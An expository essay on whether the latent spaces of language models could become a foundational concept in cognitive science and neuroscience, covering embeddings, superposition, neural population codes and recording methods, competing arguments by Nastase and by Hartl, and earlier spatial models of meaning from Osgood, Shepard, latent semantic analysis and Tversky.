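# Could the latent spaces of language models become a foundational concept in cognitive science and neuroscience?

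## What a latent space is, in a language model and in a brain

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. It uses billions of numerical settings, fixed by training on a very large body of writing, to compute how probable each possible next word is after any stretch of text. Between the text that goes in and the probabilities that come out, it works only with lists of numbers, called vectors. A vector of three numbers marks a point in ordinary space. The same geometry applies to a language model's vectors, which have thousands of numbers. A model's latent space is the set of internal states it can take, treated as points in a space of this kind. The states are called "latent" because they are hidden from someone who sees only the text.

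Neuroscientists describe brains in similar terms, because the activity of many neurons at one moment is also a list of numbers. Nastase, Zada and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying the structures of language in a neural population code*, argue that the human brain and language models have arrived at the same general format for language. The term "latent space" does not cover quite the same thing in brains and in models, so anyone judging that argument, or the larger idea that latent space belongs among the basic concepts of cognitive science, needs to know what it covers in each.

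### From a word to a vector

The program first cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words ("running" may become "run" and "ning"). A large table has a row for each token, which holds the token's vector, called its input embedding. Llama 2 7B, an open model from Meta, has 32,000 tokens, each with a vector of 4,096 numbers (Guha 2026, *Representational Capacity*). These numbers start out random, and training adjusts them, along with the rest of the model, to improve its predictions.

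The vector then passes through a stack of layers, a few dozen in a model of this size. *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* (2026) writes out what each layer does, which in words comes to:

new vector = old vector + attention update + feed-forward update

So a layer adds to the vector instead of replacing it, and the vector has 4,096 numbers throughout. The feed-forward update at each position in the text depends only on the vector at that position. The attention update also depends on the vectors at earlier positions, and it is the only step by which one word can affect another word's vector. It is computed by components called attention heads. Each head gives every earlier word a weight based on how well its vector matches the current word's vector on some learned criterion, then adds information from those words in proportion to their weights.

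Nastase and colleagues illustrate the effect with the word "game". In "The fans watched the game" and "The poachers sold the game", the word starts from the same row of numbers in the table. Attention heads then add material from "fans" and "watched" in one sentence and from "poachers" and "sold" in the other. The two vectors move apart through the layers, one toward matches and tournaments, the other toward deer and ivory. Zhang, Chai and colleagues (2026) point out in *Linguistics and human brain* that older word vectors, such as those of the program Word2Vec, give each word a single fixed vector, which cannot separate its senses. After the last layer, the language model converts the vector at the final position into a probability for every token in the vocabulary.

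### Distance, direction and cosine

Each number in the list is one dimension, or axis, of the space. In a model with only three dimensions, dog might be (2, 1, 0), wolf (2, 2, 0) and car (0, 1, 3). The straight-line distance from dog to wolf would then be 1, and from dog to car about 3.6.

More often researchers compare angles. Cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, measured at the origin. It is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles, and −1 if they point in opposite directions. It equals the sum of the products of their matching numbers, divided by the product of their lengths. For dog and wolf, the sum is 4 + 2 + 0 = 6, the lengths are √5 and √8, and the cosine is 0.95. For dog and car, the sum is 1, the lengths are √5 and √10, and the cosine is 0.14. Cosine similarity ignores length, so the vector (4, 2, 0) has a cosine of exactly 1 with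 dog, although it lies more than twice as far from dog as wolf does.

Directions can also have meaning. Getting from dog to wolf means adding (0, 1, 0). If the same step also led from pig to boar and from cat to wildcat, that direction would represent wildness throughout the space. The standard example is king − man + woman, which should equal queen. In practice, the result is only approximate. When Guha tried the sum on a language model's input embeddings, "queen" was only somewhere among the forty nearest tokens, even after excluding all tokens that contained "king" or "woman". That is still far better than chance, since there are tens of thousands of tokens.

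Experiments that change activations along a direction give better evidence. Guha cites work from 2024 in which researchers at Anthropic extracted millions of directions from the activations of Claude 3 Sonnet. One of them corresponded to the Golden Gate Bridge, and when the researchers amplified the activations along such directions, the model's behaviour shifted in predictable ways. A single coordinate of a real model is much less informative, because it typically rises and falls with a mix of unrelated things.

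### More directions than dimensions

A space of 4,096 dimensions can hold at most 4,096 mutually perpendicular directions. If every concept needed its own perpendicular direction, Llama 2 7B could not cover even its vocabulary. It can represent many more concepts if their directions only have to be nearly perpendicular. This would not help on a sheet of paper, where two perpendicular lines leave no room for a third at 85 degrees to both, but it helps enormously in high dimensions. Perpendicular directions have a cosine of 0, and the cosine of two random directions is a sum of thousands of small positive and negative terms that mostly cancel. Its typical size is 1 divided by the square root of the number of dimensions, which is 1/64, or about 0.016, in a space of 4,096. The engineer Eric Drexler calculates in *LLMs and Beyond* (2025) that such a space can hold more than 10<sup>20</sup> vectors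 with no two having a cosine above 0.15.

That figure depends almost entirely on how much overlap between directions one tolerates. Guha tried to estimate the tolerance from the models themselves, by comparing the input embeddings of all pairs of tokens and finding the cosine similarity at which the bulk of unrelated pairs gives way to a thin tail of related ones. For Llama 2 7B that threshold is 0.0645, and Guha's formula then allows about 40 million nearly independent directions. Guha's simpler version of the formula gives roughly two billion for the same model, so even the order of magnitude is uncertain. Guha stresses that these numbers describe capacity, which a model may or may not use.

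Language models seem to represent many more things than they have dimensions, a condition known as superposition. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu, Liu and Gore, 2025) found this in four families of open models. It also found that the squared overlap between representations falls in inverse proportion to the number of dimensions, as theory predicts.

In superposition, every concept active at a given moment adds a little noise to the reading of the others. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) calculate how much in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*. If a text activates at most *k* features, and any two features overlap by less than ε/*k*, the noise in any one reading stays below ε. From this they prove that the number of features a layer can store grows exponentially with its dimensions, while the number of dimensions required grows roughly with the square of *k*. Superposition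 therefore suits material like language, where any one sentence involves only a few of the possible subjects. The proof covers linear readout, which takes a weighted sum of the activations, as do the regressions that link models to brain recordings. A non-linear decoder could work with fewer dimensions.

Near-independence is desirable only between unrelated features. *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that overlap between related features is itself informative. The features for "dog" and "wolf", for example, should have a high cosine similarity.

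### Dimensions and parameters

Popular accounts often confuse the number of dimensions with the far larger number of parameters. In The Technium's *Latent Space as a New Medium*, technology writer Kevin Kelly describes a map in "billions of dimensions" and then equates its billions of directions with the model's parameters. Parameters are the settings that training adjusts, and they stay fixed while the model runs. Llama 2 7B has about 7 billion parameters but only 4,096 dimensions.

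The two numbers are related. The input table has 32,000 × 4,096 parameters, about 131 million, and a matrix that turns one vector of 4,096 numbers into another has nearly 17 million. These parameters determine where a point is placed and how it moves, but the point, which changes with every word of the text, has only 4,096 coordinates. Kelly's picture of a space with a vast number of meaningful directions still holds, provided the directions are the nearly perpendicular ones described in the last few paragraphs.

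### One name for several spaces

Drexler lists nine near-synonyms for latent space, from "semantic space" to "neural state space", but using one name for different things causes more trouble.

Some writers use "latent space" to mean the table of input embeddings, in which each token has one position regardless of context. Guha's glossary uses "embedding" only for these vectors and calls everything after the first layer a "latent". Nastase and colleagues, like most people who compare models with brains, use "embedding" for the vector at any layer. *The Latent Space* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) defines a language model's latent space as the whole family of spaces that its layers form, through which a text traces a path. Comparisons with the brain usually treat one layer at a time as the latent space. That is the most useful sense, since the layers have the same number of dimensions but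 arrange the same text differently.

The term has a different meaning in image generators, which compress a picture into a small grid of codes that a decoder can turn back into the picture. Yu and colleagues explain that training for reconstruction gives this space a smooth shape, so that a point halfway between two encoded pictures decodes into a plausible picture. Language models are trained on prediction, which does not impose such a shape. The familiar demonstrations of one face gradually turning into another are therefore poor evidence about the latent space of a language model.

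Neuroscientists often use "latent" for hidden variables that they infer from recordings. They record many neurons and look for a few shared patterns that account for most of the activity. *Canalization of neural dynamics by δ-protocadherins in the developing zebrafish optic tectum* (2026) found that five patterns captured about 90% of the variance in the visual midbrain of nine zebrafish larvae. These five variables are a statistical summary, whereas an engineer can read out all 4,096 numbers of a model's layer exactly and repeatedly. Statistical summaries like this can mislead. *Latent circuit inference from heterogeneous neural responses during cognitive tasks* (2025) warns that when the method ignores the task, the variables it finds may be unrelated to how the animal performs it. *The geometry of cognition* (2026) similarly treats a neural manifold, the shape that the states of a neural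 population trace out, as an inference from the data, since a picture produced by a projection method does not establish that a manifold exists.

### Neurons as axes

The closest counterpart in the brain to a layer's activations is the firing rates of a group of neurons, before any such summary. A neuron's firing rate is the number of brief electrical impulses it sends out per second. In *Neural and perceptual manifolds regarded geometrically*, Westheimer (2026) represents the rate of one neuron as a point on a line, the rates of two neurons as a point on a plane, and the rates of *n* neurons as a point in *n* dimensions, which he calls the state of the system.

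In a population code, the joint activity of neurons carries information that no single neuron does. Suppose the toy vectors above are the firing rates of three neurons. The first neuron fires equally for dog and wolf, so its rate cannot distinguish them, and the second fires equally for dog and car. Together, the two rates separate all three words. Nastase and colleagues note that neuroscientists find population codes almost everywhere they look, including in vision, movement control and cognition. They also note that individual neurons, like the units of a language model, tend to respond to a mixture of features.

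The likeness is limited, which matters for any argument based on it. A language model passes each word through its stack of layers once, whereas populations of neurons in a brain keep changing their own state through recurrent connections while also passing activity to other regions. Researchers also can't observe a brain's full state. Recordings cover hundreds or thousands of its tens of billions of neurons, and Westheimer cautions that conclusions drawn from them hold only for the neurons sampled.

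### What the recordings pick up

Many studies of language do not record neurons one by one at all. Zhang and colleagues compare the main methods as follows.

| Method | What it measures | Resolution in space | Resolution in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functional MRI (fMRI) | Blood oxygen, which changes after neurons have been active | Millimetres | Seconds |
| Electroencephalography (EEG) | Electric fields at the scalp | Centimetres | Milliseconds |
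| Magnetoencephalography (MEG) | Magnetic fields outside the head | Under a centimetre | Milliseconds |
| Electrocorticography (ECoG) | Electrical potentials on the brain's surface | Millimetres | Under a millisecond |
| Stereo-EEG (SEEG) | Electrical potentials deep in the brain | Millimetres | Under a millisecond |
| Single-cell recording | Impulses of individual neurons | Single neurons | Milliseconds or finer |

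With fMRI, each axis of the space is the signal from one voxel, a small cube of tissue. The signal peaks six to eight seconds after the neural activity that caused it. People say two or three words a second, so by the time the response to a word peaks, the listener has heard a dozen more, and the scanner records a blend of the responses to all of them. The advantage of fMRI is that it can cover the whole brain in healthy volunteers.

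Electrodes on or in the brain record fast enough to follow single words, but only patients have them, mostly people with severe epilepsy, and doctors choose the sites for medical reasons. Each electrode also records many neurons at once. *Shared and language-specific phonological processing in the human temporal lobe* (2025) describes grids whose contacts are 1.17 mm wide and 4 mm apart, each picking up tens to hundreds of thousands of cells. According to the review *Neural correlates of perceptual consciousness from within* (2026), surface and depth electrodes both reflect populations that span several cubic millimetres. Recording single cells requires much finer wires or arrays of microelectrodes.

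Jamali, Grannan and colleagues (2024), in *Semantic encoding during language comprehension at single-cell resolution*, used such instruments during surgery on 13 awake patients. They recorded 287 neurons in the left prefrontal cortex while the patients listened to sentences, and they sorted the words into nine groups by meaning, such as food, animals and actions. Forty-eight of the neurons responded selectively to particular groups. A decoder using the joint activity of those 48 picked the right group for new words 36% of the time, compared with 11% by guessing. Selectivity also depended on context. When seven of the patients heard the same words in scrambled order, the selectivity of the nine selective neurons tested this way fell from 0.34 to 0.19, on a scale where 1 means that a neuron responds to only one group.

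This is a population code for meaning that shifts with the sentence, but it fits the account of Nastase and colleagues imperfectly. Most of the selective cells responded to a single group, whereas mixed tuning would suggest responses to several, and more than four fifths of all the neurons showed no selectivity for meaning. *Lack of context modulation in human single neuron responses* (2025) reports recordings from two other regions, the hippocampus and amygdala, deep in the temporal lobe, made while patients learned two stories about the same person or place. Of the cells that responded to the person or place, 97% did so regardless of the story. Some populations of neurons in the brain therefore lack the sensitivity to context that makes a language model's layers distinctive.

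Whether a code is detected can also depend on the instrument. *Top-down semantic predictions align phonetic neuronal dynamics in human superior temporal gyrus* (2026) studied three patients who had both surface grids and microelectrodes. It found that small groups of neurons carried information about speech sounds and word meanings, while the nearest contacts of the surface grid showed no detectable change in signal power.

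## What the claim says and what would make a concept foundational

People who want to make latent space a basic concept of cognitive science mean at least three different things by this. Evidence for one can have no bearing on the others, so they are worth separating before looking at any measurements.

### Three versions of the claim

The weakest version, the tool claim, is that the latent spaces of language models are useful for studying minds, however differently brains work. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) takes this position on grammar. It recommends extracting a theory of syntax from language models because researchers can look inside them, whereas linguists usually have to infer structure from what people say. It also says that the models almost certainly process language in a completely different way from the brain, given their architecture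 and lack of a body. In *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!*, Futrell and Mahowald (2026) ask more broadly whether language models can inform the language sciences, through an imagined conversation between a formal theorist and a computational scientist.

The stronger, shared-code claim is that brains and language models encode meaning in spaces with similar structure. Nastase, Zada and their co-authors hold a version of it. So do López-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues (2025), who reviewed 25 fMRI studies and concluded that models and brains may share abstract structure. They connect this with the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, the idea that models converge on one representation of the real world as they improve. In *Neural Correlates of Language Models Are Specific to Human Language*, Parra (2026) notes that researchers have taken correlations between model states and fMRI responses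 as evidence of such similarity, and tests whether the correlations are robust.

The strongest version is the general-principle claim that cognition, in any creature or machine, consists of building and moving through such spaces. *Remapping and navigation of an embedding space via error minimization* (Hartl, Pio-Lopez and colleagues, 2026) defends this claim for everything from single cells to language models.

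The strongest claim does not imply the middle one. A bat and a language model could both think by moving through spaces that had nothing in common. The general principle would then be true without a shared code. People and language models could also share a code for language from which we could learn nothing about flatworms.

### The argument from language

Nastase and colleagues are arguing against a tradition, dominant since Noam Chomsky's work of the 1950s, that treats language as a system of symbolic rules for combining words. As numbered premises, their case is roughly this:

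1. Programs with hand-written rules never coped with everyday language, and large language models do.
2. Language models succeed because they put every kind of linguistic pattern into one high-dimensional space, and because they learn those patterns statistically, from words in context.
3. Brains also use population codes, and people also learn from statistical patterns in context.
4. Brains and language models have therefore probably converged on the same format for language.
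5. Language models manage without the built-in categories of formal linguistics, so perhaps the brain does too.

They conclude that refining rule-based theories will not explain how language arises from neural activity, and that the field needs a new kind of theory.

They support the first premise with the example of SHRDLU, Terry Winograd's program of the early 1970s, which manipulated blocks in a small simulated world. Programs like it did well on narrow problems, but someone had to write all the rules, and the programs could not handle the ambiguity of ordinary language.

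Their best examples concern the second premise. The verb "make" goes with an open-ended range of adjectives: he made her happy, sad or worried. "Drive" takes a narrower range. He can drive her crazy, insane or bananas, but "he drove her sad" is not English. A theorist might look for a concise rule, and Nastase and colleagues come close to one when they describe the pattern as a restriction to adjectives for a loss of composure. But anger is also a loss of composure, and "he drove her angry" sounds odd. A language model encodes which combinations occur, as far as this helps it to predict text, without needing an exact rule. It treats regular and irregular past tenses in the same way.

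The case for *one* space rests more on examples where sound, grammar, meaning and context all affect a single choice, such as the choice between "gave her a book" and "gave a book to her". Both are fine, but "returned her the book" is awkward, because longer and more formal verbs don't fit that order well. The choice also depends on the length of the phrases, whether the recipient is alive ("gave the library the book" is worse than "gave the book to the library"), and what the conversation is already about. A vector that carries all of this information at once seems a more plausible explanation of how the choice is made than separate modules, each with its own notation.

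One objection is that statistical learning could still produce rules, such as the one English speakers seem to follow when they say "the keys to the cabinet were missing", matching the verb to "keys" rather than the nearer "cabinet". Nastase and colleagues answer by distinguishing rules from conventions. A rule is a compact symbolic statement that extrapolates beyond experience, while a convention is a complex statistical regularity that comes from experience. On their account, speakers and language models both learn conventions, so densely that they can handle new sentences by interpolating between familiar ones. This can be tested, because a rule of agreement should work equally well for any nouns, whereas interpolation should get worse as sentences become less like anything in the learner's experience.

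A related objection is that a language model may be only new hardware for the old symbolic procedure. This relies on the neuroscientist David Marr's distinction between what a system computes, the procedure it uses and the hardware that runs it. Nastase and colleagues reply that symbolic theories and language models differ at every level. In a symbolic theory, the goal is a set of grammatical rules and the procedure manipulates discrete symbols, while in a language model, the goal is good probabilities for the next token and the procedure transforms continuous vectors.

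The fourth premise is harder to state precisely. Nastase and colleagues concede that language models differ from brains in circuitry, learning rule, objective and training material. They also accept that an encoding model, a regression that predicts brain activity from a model's embeddings, cannot by itself show that language models and brains use a similar algorithm. They say they are defending the claim that both use the same *format*, a distributed, high-dimensional population code. This claim is modest, since a language area that used such a code would share that format with areas for seeing and reaching.

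The same paper later makes a stronger claim, that language models learn an internal *geometry* similar enough to ours to support conversation. Two systems share a geometry if they put the same things near each other and the same things far apart, and they could easily share a format without doing this. A language model's latent space would be informative about what a brain represents only if the two shared a geometry, so the claim about geometry is the one that needs measurements to support it.

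On the fifth premise, language models show that a system can master language without built-in grammar, but people may not learn it this way, particularly since a person would need thousands of years to read the text used to train a recent model. Nastase and colleagues acknowledge this gap, and reply that experiments with child-sized amounts of text suggest that at least some skills, such as syntax, can be learned from much less text.

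### The argument from flatworms

Hartl and his co-authors begin from William James's definition of intelligence as a fixed goal with variable means of achieving it. Their argument has five steps:

1. A goal is a position in some space of possible states, and a system is competent to the degree that it can get there from many starting points by reducing its deviation from the goal. They call this navigation.
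2. Animals navigate ordinary space, but cells and tissues also navigate, through spaces of gene activity or body shape.
3. A system that learns must also update its internal version of the space. They call this remapping, and one example is the new map that the hippocampus forms when an animal enters an unfamiliar place.
4. Artificial systems such as language models also remap and navigate.
5. Remapping and navigation, driven by the reduction of error, are therefore common to all cognition, whatever the system is made of.

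Tadpoles illustrate the second step. When experimenters scramble a tadpole's face, its parts still rearrange into a normal frog's face, by routes they never take in normal development.

Their most striking example is a planarian, a flatworm that can regrow its head. Barium blocks the channels that let potassium ions in and out of cells. Emmons-Bell, Durant and colleagues reported in *Regenerative Adaptation to Electrochemical Perturbation in Planaria* that worms in a barium solution lose their heads, then grow new ones that tolerate it. Hartl and colleagues treat each gene's activity as one axis of a space with tens of thousands of dimensions. In their description, barium knocks the worm out of its normal state, and the worm moves through this space until it reaches a region where its cells function again. They say that planarians do not meet barium in the wild, so evolution should not have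 prepared a specific response, and that there is too little time to try out genes at random. They conclude that the cells must have some general method of finding solutions.

In the newest version of the experiment, reported in *Transcriptional Profiling of Planarian Regeneration Habituating to Physiological Stressor*, Kapsetaki, Landsberger and Levin (2026) put 50 worms into barium one by one. After 23 days they measured gene activity in 12 that had regrown their heads. They compared these with six intact worms from plain water and six that had regrown from tail pieces in plain water, because regrowth itself changes gene activity. The 2019 experiment had pooled its worms and lacked this last control. Of about 39,700 genes, 69 were more active and 63 less active in the barium worms than in the intact ones. Only 42 of these 132 also differed in the worms that had regrown from tails. Several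 of the more active genes help regulate the flow of ions, which barium disrupts.

The response is small and well targeted, but it is much less clear whether the worms searched for it. Ten of the 12 worms had similar patterns of gene activity and the other two formed a possible second group, which Kapsetaki and colleagues interpret as two attractors in a space of solutions. But the worms were clones in identical dishes, so a ready-made stress response would also produce similar patterns. Compared with the other two, the ten also showed more activity in pathways that deal with metals such as copper and cadmium, so the cells may have adapted an existing defence. The team sampled only worms that had fully recovered, and because the measurement destroys the worm, nobody has yet tracked gene activity in a single worm as it adapts. The experiment establishes which patterns of gene activity successful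 worms end up with, but the claim that they navigated to those patterns is an interpretation.

In the fourth step, Hartl and colleagues count it as remapping when attention updates a token's vector using the words around it. But when a language model is running, attention moves a point through a space that training has already shaped, which looks more like navigation. Training would be remapping in the sense that fits the hippocampus. They do argue that attention reduces a kind of error as it runs, because it is mathematically equivalent to a step in a Hopfield network, a type of memory that starts from a noisy pattern and settles into the nearest stored one. Their description better fits diffusion models, which generate images by starting with random noise and removing a little at a time.

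A space that a scientist uses to describe a system may not be one that the system itself uses. Biologists chose to plot the worm's state on axes of gene activity. A language model, however, computes its next word from its vectors, and changing them changes what it writes. Unless Hartl and colleagues can show that cells use such a space in a similar way, "latent space" means less for a flatworm than for a language model, and their principle is harder to test.

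### When psychology adopted information theory

Psychology has borrowed a mathematical concept from engineering before. In 1948 Claude Shannon, working on communication systems, defined a measure of uncertainty. If the possible messages have probabilities *p*<sub>1</sub>, *p*<sub>2</sub> and so on, the uncertainty in bits is

H = −Σ *p*<sub>i</sub> log<sub>2</sub> *p*<sub>i</sub>

This comes to 3 bits for eight equally likely messages and 2 bits for four. Psychologists quickly applied such ideas to pattern perception, judgments of proportion and the time people need to choose between responses, as Nelson describes in *From Efficient Coding to Information Gain*. Early experiments on choice seemed to show a simple law, that average response time rises linearly with the number of bits, but researchers soon found exceptions.

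By 1961 the engineer John R. Pierce had called much of this work "a mere association of new terms with old and vague ideas", in a passage reproduced in Mind Hacks' *Information theory and psychology* (2016). Within a couple of decades psychologists had largely stopped using information theory. Nelson, citing a 2003 paper by the mathematical psychologist R. Duncan Luce, attributes this partly to the difficulty of quantifying how people perceive uncertainty.

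Luce thought the deepest problem was that Shannon's measure ignores what the messages are. Eight equally likely tones carry 3 bits whether they are nearly identical or octaves apart, and swapping their labels doesn't change that number. But the differences matter a great deal to a listener. When people judged the loudness of a series of tones in experiments, each judgment depended strongly on the previous one if the two tones were close in loudness, and hardly at all if they were far apart.

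This objection does not apply to latent space, which consists of exactly the distances that Shannon's measure leaves out. But Pierce's complaint easily applies, because one could rename a concept "a region of latent space" and thinking "a trajectory" without learning anything about either.

The episode was still partly a success. Xiong and Proctor (2018), in *Information Processing*, credit information theory and cybernetics, the study of feedback and control, with a profound influence on psychology. Boden, in *Information and Cognitive Science*, writes that information theory played almost no part in cognitive science after the field's origin, but that it made it acceptable for scientists to think about abstract processes at all. She adds that psychologists who were tired of studying only behaviour benefited from a confusion between Shannon's "information", which had nothing to do with meaning,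 and the everyday word, which does. A concept can therefore change a science by changing how scientists talk, even if it fails as a theory.

### Five tests

Nastase and colleagues cite the biologist Theodosius Dobzhansky's remark that nothing in biology makes sense except in the light of evolution. They hope that language models can give the scattered findings about language in the brain a similar common explanation. To be foundational in that sense, latent space would have to pass five tests.

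1. It adds to earlier concepts. Nastase and colleagues call language models direct descendants of the connectionist networks that psychologists have studied for decades, with far greater scale and with natural text in place of handmade examples. The newer concept has to do some work that the older ones could not.

2. The measured match between brains and models survives controls. Two systems that respond to the same story will have something in common even if they share no code for meaning, because both are affected by, for instance, where each sentence starts and stops.

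3. It can carry sentence structure. The philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn pointed out in 1988 that anyone who understands "John loves Mary" can also understand "Mary loves John". The words are the same and the meanings are not, so a space must keep track of who does what to whom, and do it for any pair of names. Nastase and colleagues reply that real language is less like algebra than this suggests, since "Tyler loves pancakes" does not reverse nearly so well. That is true, but people still understand what "pancakes love Tyler" would mean.

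4. It holds in other species. Most animals have no language, so a concept that worked only for language would belong to the study of language, however well it did there.

5. It explains as well as predicts. The University of Maryland (2026) describes a reply by Sathvik Nair and Colin Phillips to Futrell and Mahowald, which argues that explaining how people predict upcoming words takes more than probabilities estimated by a machine. An explanation should also specify what would change if the brain's space had a different shape, so that an experiment could find out.

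The tool claim could hold even if the concept failed most of these tests, because a tool only has to be useful. The shared-code claim depends most on the second and third tests, and it could be true of humans alone. The general-principle claim requires passing the fourth test. It is most likely to fail the first and fifth, because almost any changing system can be described as moving through a space of states.

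## Spaces that psychology and neuroscience used before language models

The first test is whether latent space adds to earlier concepts, and psychologists have treated meanings as points in a space since the 1950s.

### Spaces built from people's judgments

*In Defense of Spatial Models of Lexical Semantics* (Jones, Gruenenfelder and Recchia, 2011) traces the idea of representing word meanings in a space back at least to the psychologist Charles Osgood in 1952. Osgood, George Suci and Percy Tannenbaum turned it into a method, the semantic differential, in *The Measurement of Meaning* (1957). People rated words on seven-point scales between opposite adjectives, such as good–bad, strong–weak and fast–slow. Many of the scales gave nearly the same information, and a statistical analysis reduced them to three main axes: how good, how powerful and how active a thing seems. A word's position on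 these axes predicts the feelings it arouses, but is a poor guide to what the word refers to, because quite different things can seem equally good, powerful and active.

The psychologist Roger Shepard built spaces from judgments of similarity. In multidimensional scaling, people rate how alike the items in each pair are, and an algorithm arranges the items as points so that similar ones lie close together. Colours arranged this way form a wheel. In the early 1960s Shepard developed a version that needs only the rank order of the similarities. In *Perceptual-cognitive universals*, he describes a search for psychological principles with the formal elegance of the laws of physics.

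His best candidate, from 1987, concerns generalization. If one thing has some property, the strength of a creature's expectation that another thing has it too is roughly

g(d) = e<sup>−kd</sup>

where *d* is the distance between the two things in psychological space and *k* sets how quickly the expectation fades.

Shepard and Kannappan (1990), in *Connectionist Implementation of a Theory of Generalization*, explain where the exponential comes from. Suppose a bird eats a berry and falls ill. Berries within some range of colours are poisonous, but the bird does not know how wide the range is or where it starts. If the width is *s*, the chance that the range also includes a berry at distance *d* is 1 − *d*/*s*, or zero if *d* is greater than *s*. The bird has to average over the possible widths. If these are 1, 2 and 4 units, all equally likely, the chance is 42% at a distance of 1, 17% at 2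 and 8% at 3. The chance falls by at least half with each step, roughly like an exponential. Shepard found that many other assumptions about the widths lead to similar curves.

Shepard intended his universal law of generalization to apply to all intelligent creatures, and *Shepard's Universal Law Supported by Honeybees in Spatial Generalization* reports that bees follow it when they search near a landmark. Most of the human evidence came from small sets of simple stimuli until Marjieh, Jacoby and colleagues (2023), in *The Universal Law of Generalization Holds for Naturalistic Stimuli*, analysed 605,019 judgments about pictures of animals, fruits and vegetables. Some people rated how similar two pictures were. Others rated how likely an enzyme found in one animal or plant was to be in the other.

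An exponential curve explained 85% of the variance in the similarity of animals, and a straight line explained 78%. For the enzyme question, the exponential was barely better than the line (52% against 50% for animals, 20% against 18% for vegetables). A quadratic curve fit about as well as the exponential in every case. The data therefore support a steep fall that levels off, but they are weak evidence for Shepard's exact formula.

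The philosopher Peter Gärdenfors built a theory of concepts on spaces of this kind in a 2000 book. *Conceptual spaces*, an online guide to the theory, explains that the axes are qualities in which people notice differences, such as hue, pitch or sweetness, and that related axes form a domain, such as colour. A concept is a region of the space. *Concept Formation* quotes an earlier passage in which Shepard suggested the same idea, writing that a natural kind corresponds to "some region in the individual's psychological space".

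Gärdenfors added that the regions of natural concepts are convex, meaning that if two points belong to a region, so does every point on the straight line between them. If two shades count as red, every shade between them should count as red too. The theory predicts that no ordinary colour word covers two separate patches of colour space. It also suggests why people learn concepts from few examples, since anything that lies between two examples of a concept must belong to it too. Convex regions result if people remember one typical example of each concept and assign each new thing to the concept whose example is nearest, at least where distance works as it does in ordinary space.

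This works well for colour, where psychologists know the axes, but nobody has a comparable list of axes for "insurance" or "revenge".

### A space built from text

A more basic limit of scaling is that people have to supply the similarities. Landauer and Dumais (1997), in *A Solution to Plato's Problem*, complained that Shepard's laws cannot predict whether people will find cheetahs more similar to zebras or to tigers. Their alternative, latent semantic analysis (LSA), used no human judgments. Its vocabulary of 60,768 words has about 1.8 billion pairs, far too many for people to rate.

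Landauer and Dumais built a table with a row for each word and a column for each of 30,473 passages from a children's encyclopedia, and recorded how often each word occurred in each passage. They gave less weight to words that occur everywhere, then used singular value decomposition to compress each row to about 300 numbers. The cosine between two rows measured how similar the words were.

Compression can also improve estimates of how similar words are. Landauer and Dumais give the example of someone who estimates by eye that house A is 5 units from both B and C, and that B and C are 8 units apart. If all three houses stand on one straight road, these estimates can't all be right, and changing them to 4.5, 4.5 and 9 probably improves every one. Forcing words into a limited number of dimensions has a similar effect, because each estimate of similarity has to fit with all the others. "Overweight"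 and "corpulent" seldom occur in the same passage, but they can end up close together because they occur with similar words.

Landauer and Dumais tested LSA on 80 questions from an English exam, each asking which of four words was closest in meaning to a given word. LSA got 64.4% right, and applicants from non-English-speaking countries to American colleges averaged 64.5%. After a correction for guessing, LSA scored 52.5% with 300 dimensions, but only 16% with no compression and 13% with two or three dimensions, the number Osgood and most users of scaling had worked with.

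Landauer and Dumais offer a cautious interpretation, that much of what people know about words can be recovered from how others use them, and a radical one, that LSA's mechanism is "a possible theory about all human knowledge acquisition". The radical interpretation is close to the general-principle claim, which came a quarter of a century later, although they did not suppose that the brain literally performs a singular value decomposition.

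LSA ignored word order, so "dog bites man" and "man bites dog" had the same vector. Its inventors doubted that it could handle grammar. Contreras Kallens and Christiansen (2024) trace a line of increasingly sophisticated models from the early 1990s, when researchers used word co-occurrence to recover word categories, to large language models.

### Tversky's objection

All of these spaces treat similarity as closeness. Tversky (1977), in *Features of Similarity*, argued that human similarity does not behave like closeness at all. Any distance has to obey three rules:

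- Minimality: everything is at distance zero from itself, so all things are equally similar to themselves.
- Symmetry: the distance from A to B equals the distance from B to A.
- The triangle inequality: going from A to C by way of B is never shorter than going directly.

Tversky thought minimality doubtful, because people recognise some things as themselves more reliably than others. But he objected mainly to symmetry. People say that an ellipse is like a circle and that a son resembles his father, but they seldom say the reverse. Of 69 Israeli students, 66 preferred "North Korea is similar to Red China" to "Red China is similar to North Korea". When two groups of 77 rated 21 pairs of countries in opposite orders, they gave higher similarity ratings on average when the less prominent country came first.

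The effect appeared in errors as well as ratings. In another experiment, people saw two letters flash up in turn and decided whether they were the same. They wrongly accepted a letter such as F as a match for a standard such as E, which contains all of F's lines, 17.1% of the time, compared with 12.4% when the roles were reversed.

He offered only an example against the triangle inequality. Jamaica was similar to Cuba because of its location, and Cuba to Russia because of its politics, but Jamaica and Russia were not similar at all.

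Tversky proposed replacing distance with a comparison of features:

S(a, b) = θf(A ∩ B) − αf(A − B) − βf(B − A)

Here A and B are the sets of features of the two things, and *f* measures how prominent a set of features is. Shared features raise the similarity and distinctive ones lower it. Suppose China has 12 features, North Korea has 6, and they share 4. People focus on whatever they mention first, so α is larger than β, say α = 0.5 and β = 0.2, with θ = 1. North Korea's similarity to China is then 4 − 1 − 1.6 = 1.4, but China's similarity to North Korea is 4 − 4 − 0.4 = −0.4, because China's many distinctive features are now multiplied by the larger weight.

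One reply is that the asymmetry in ratings is fragile. Aguilar and Medin (1999), in *Asymmetries of comparison*, tried to extend Tversky's result and at first could not reproduce it. American students rated the similarity of country pairs at 5.48 on a nine-point scale when the prominent country came second and 5.39 when it came first. They rated animal pairs at 4.88 in either order. A second experiment also found no asymmetry in similarity ratings. The asymmetry finally appeared when the same people rated both directions. These results weaken the evidence from countries, but not the evidence from mistakes about letters.

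Jones and colleagues give a deeper reply, which is that a space describes what is in memory, while behaviour also depends on how people search it. They studied word association, in which "stork" makes people think of "baby" far more often than the other way round. In one of their spaces, "baby" is the 22nd nearest word to "stork", but "stork" is only the 9,279th nearest to "baby". The simplest rule for choosing a response divides each candidate's similarity to the given word by the total similarity of all its competitors. This produces asymmetric answers even though the distance between two words is the same in both directions.

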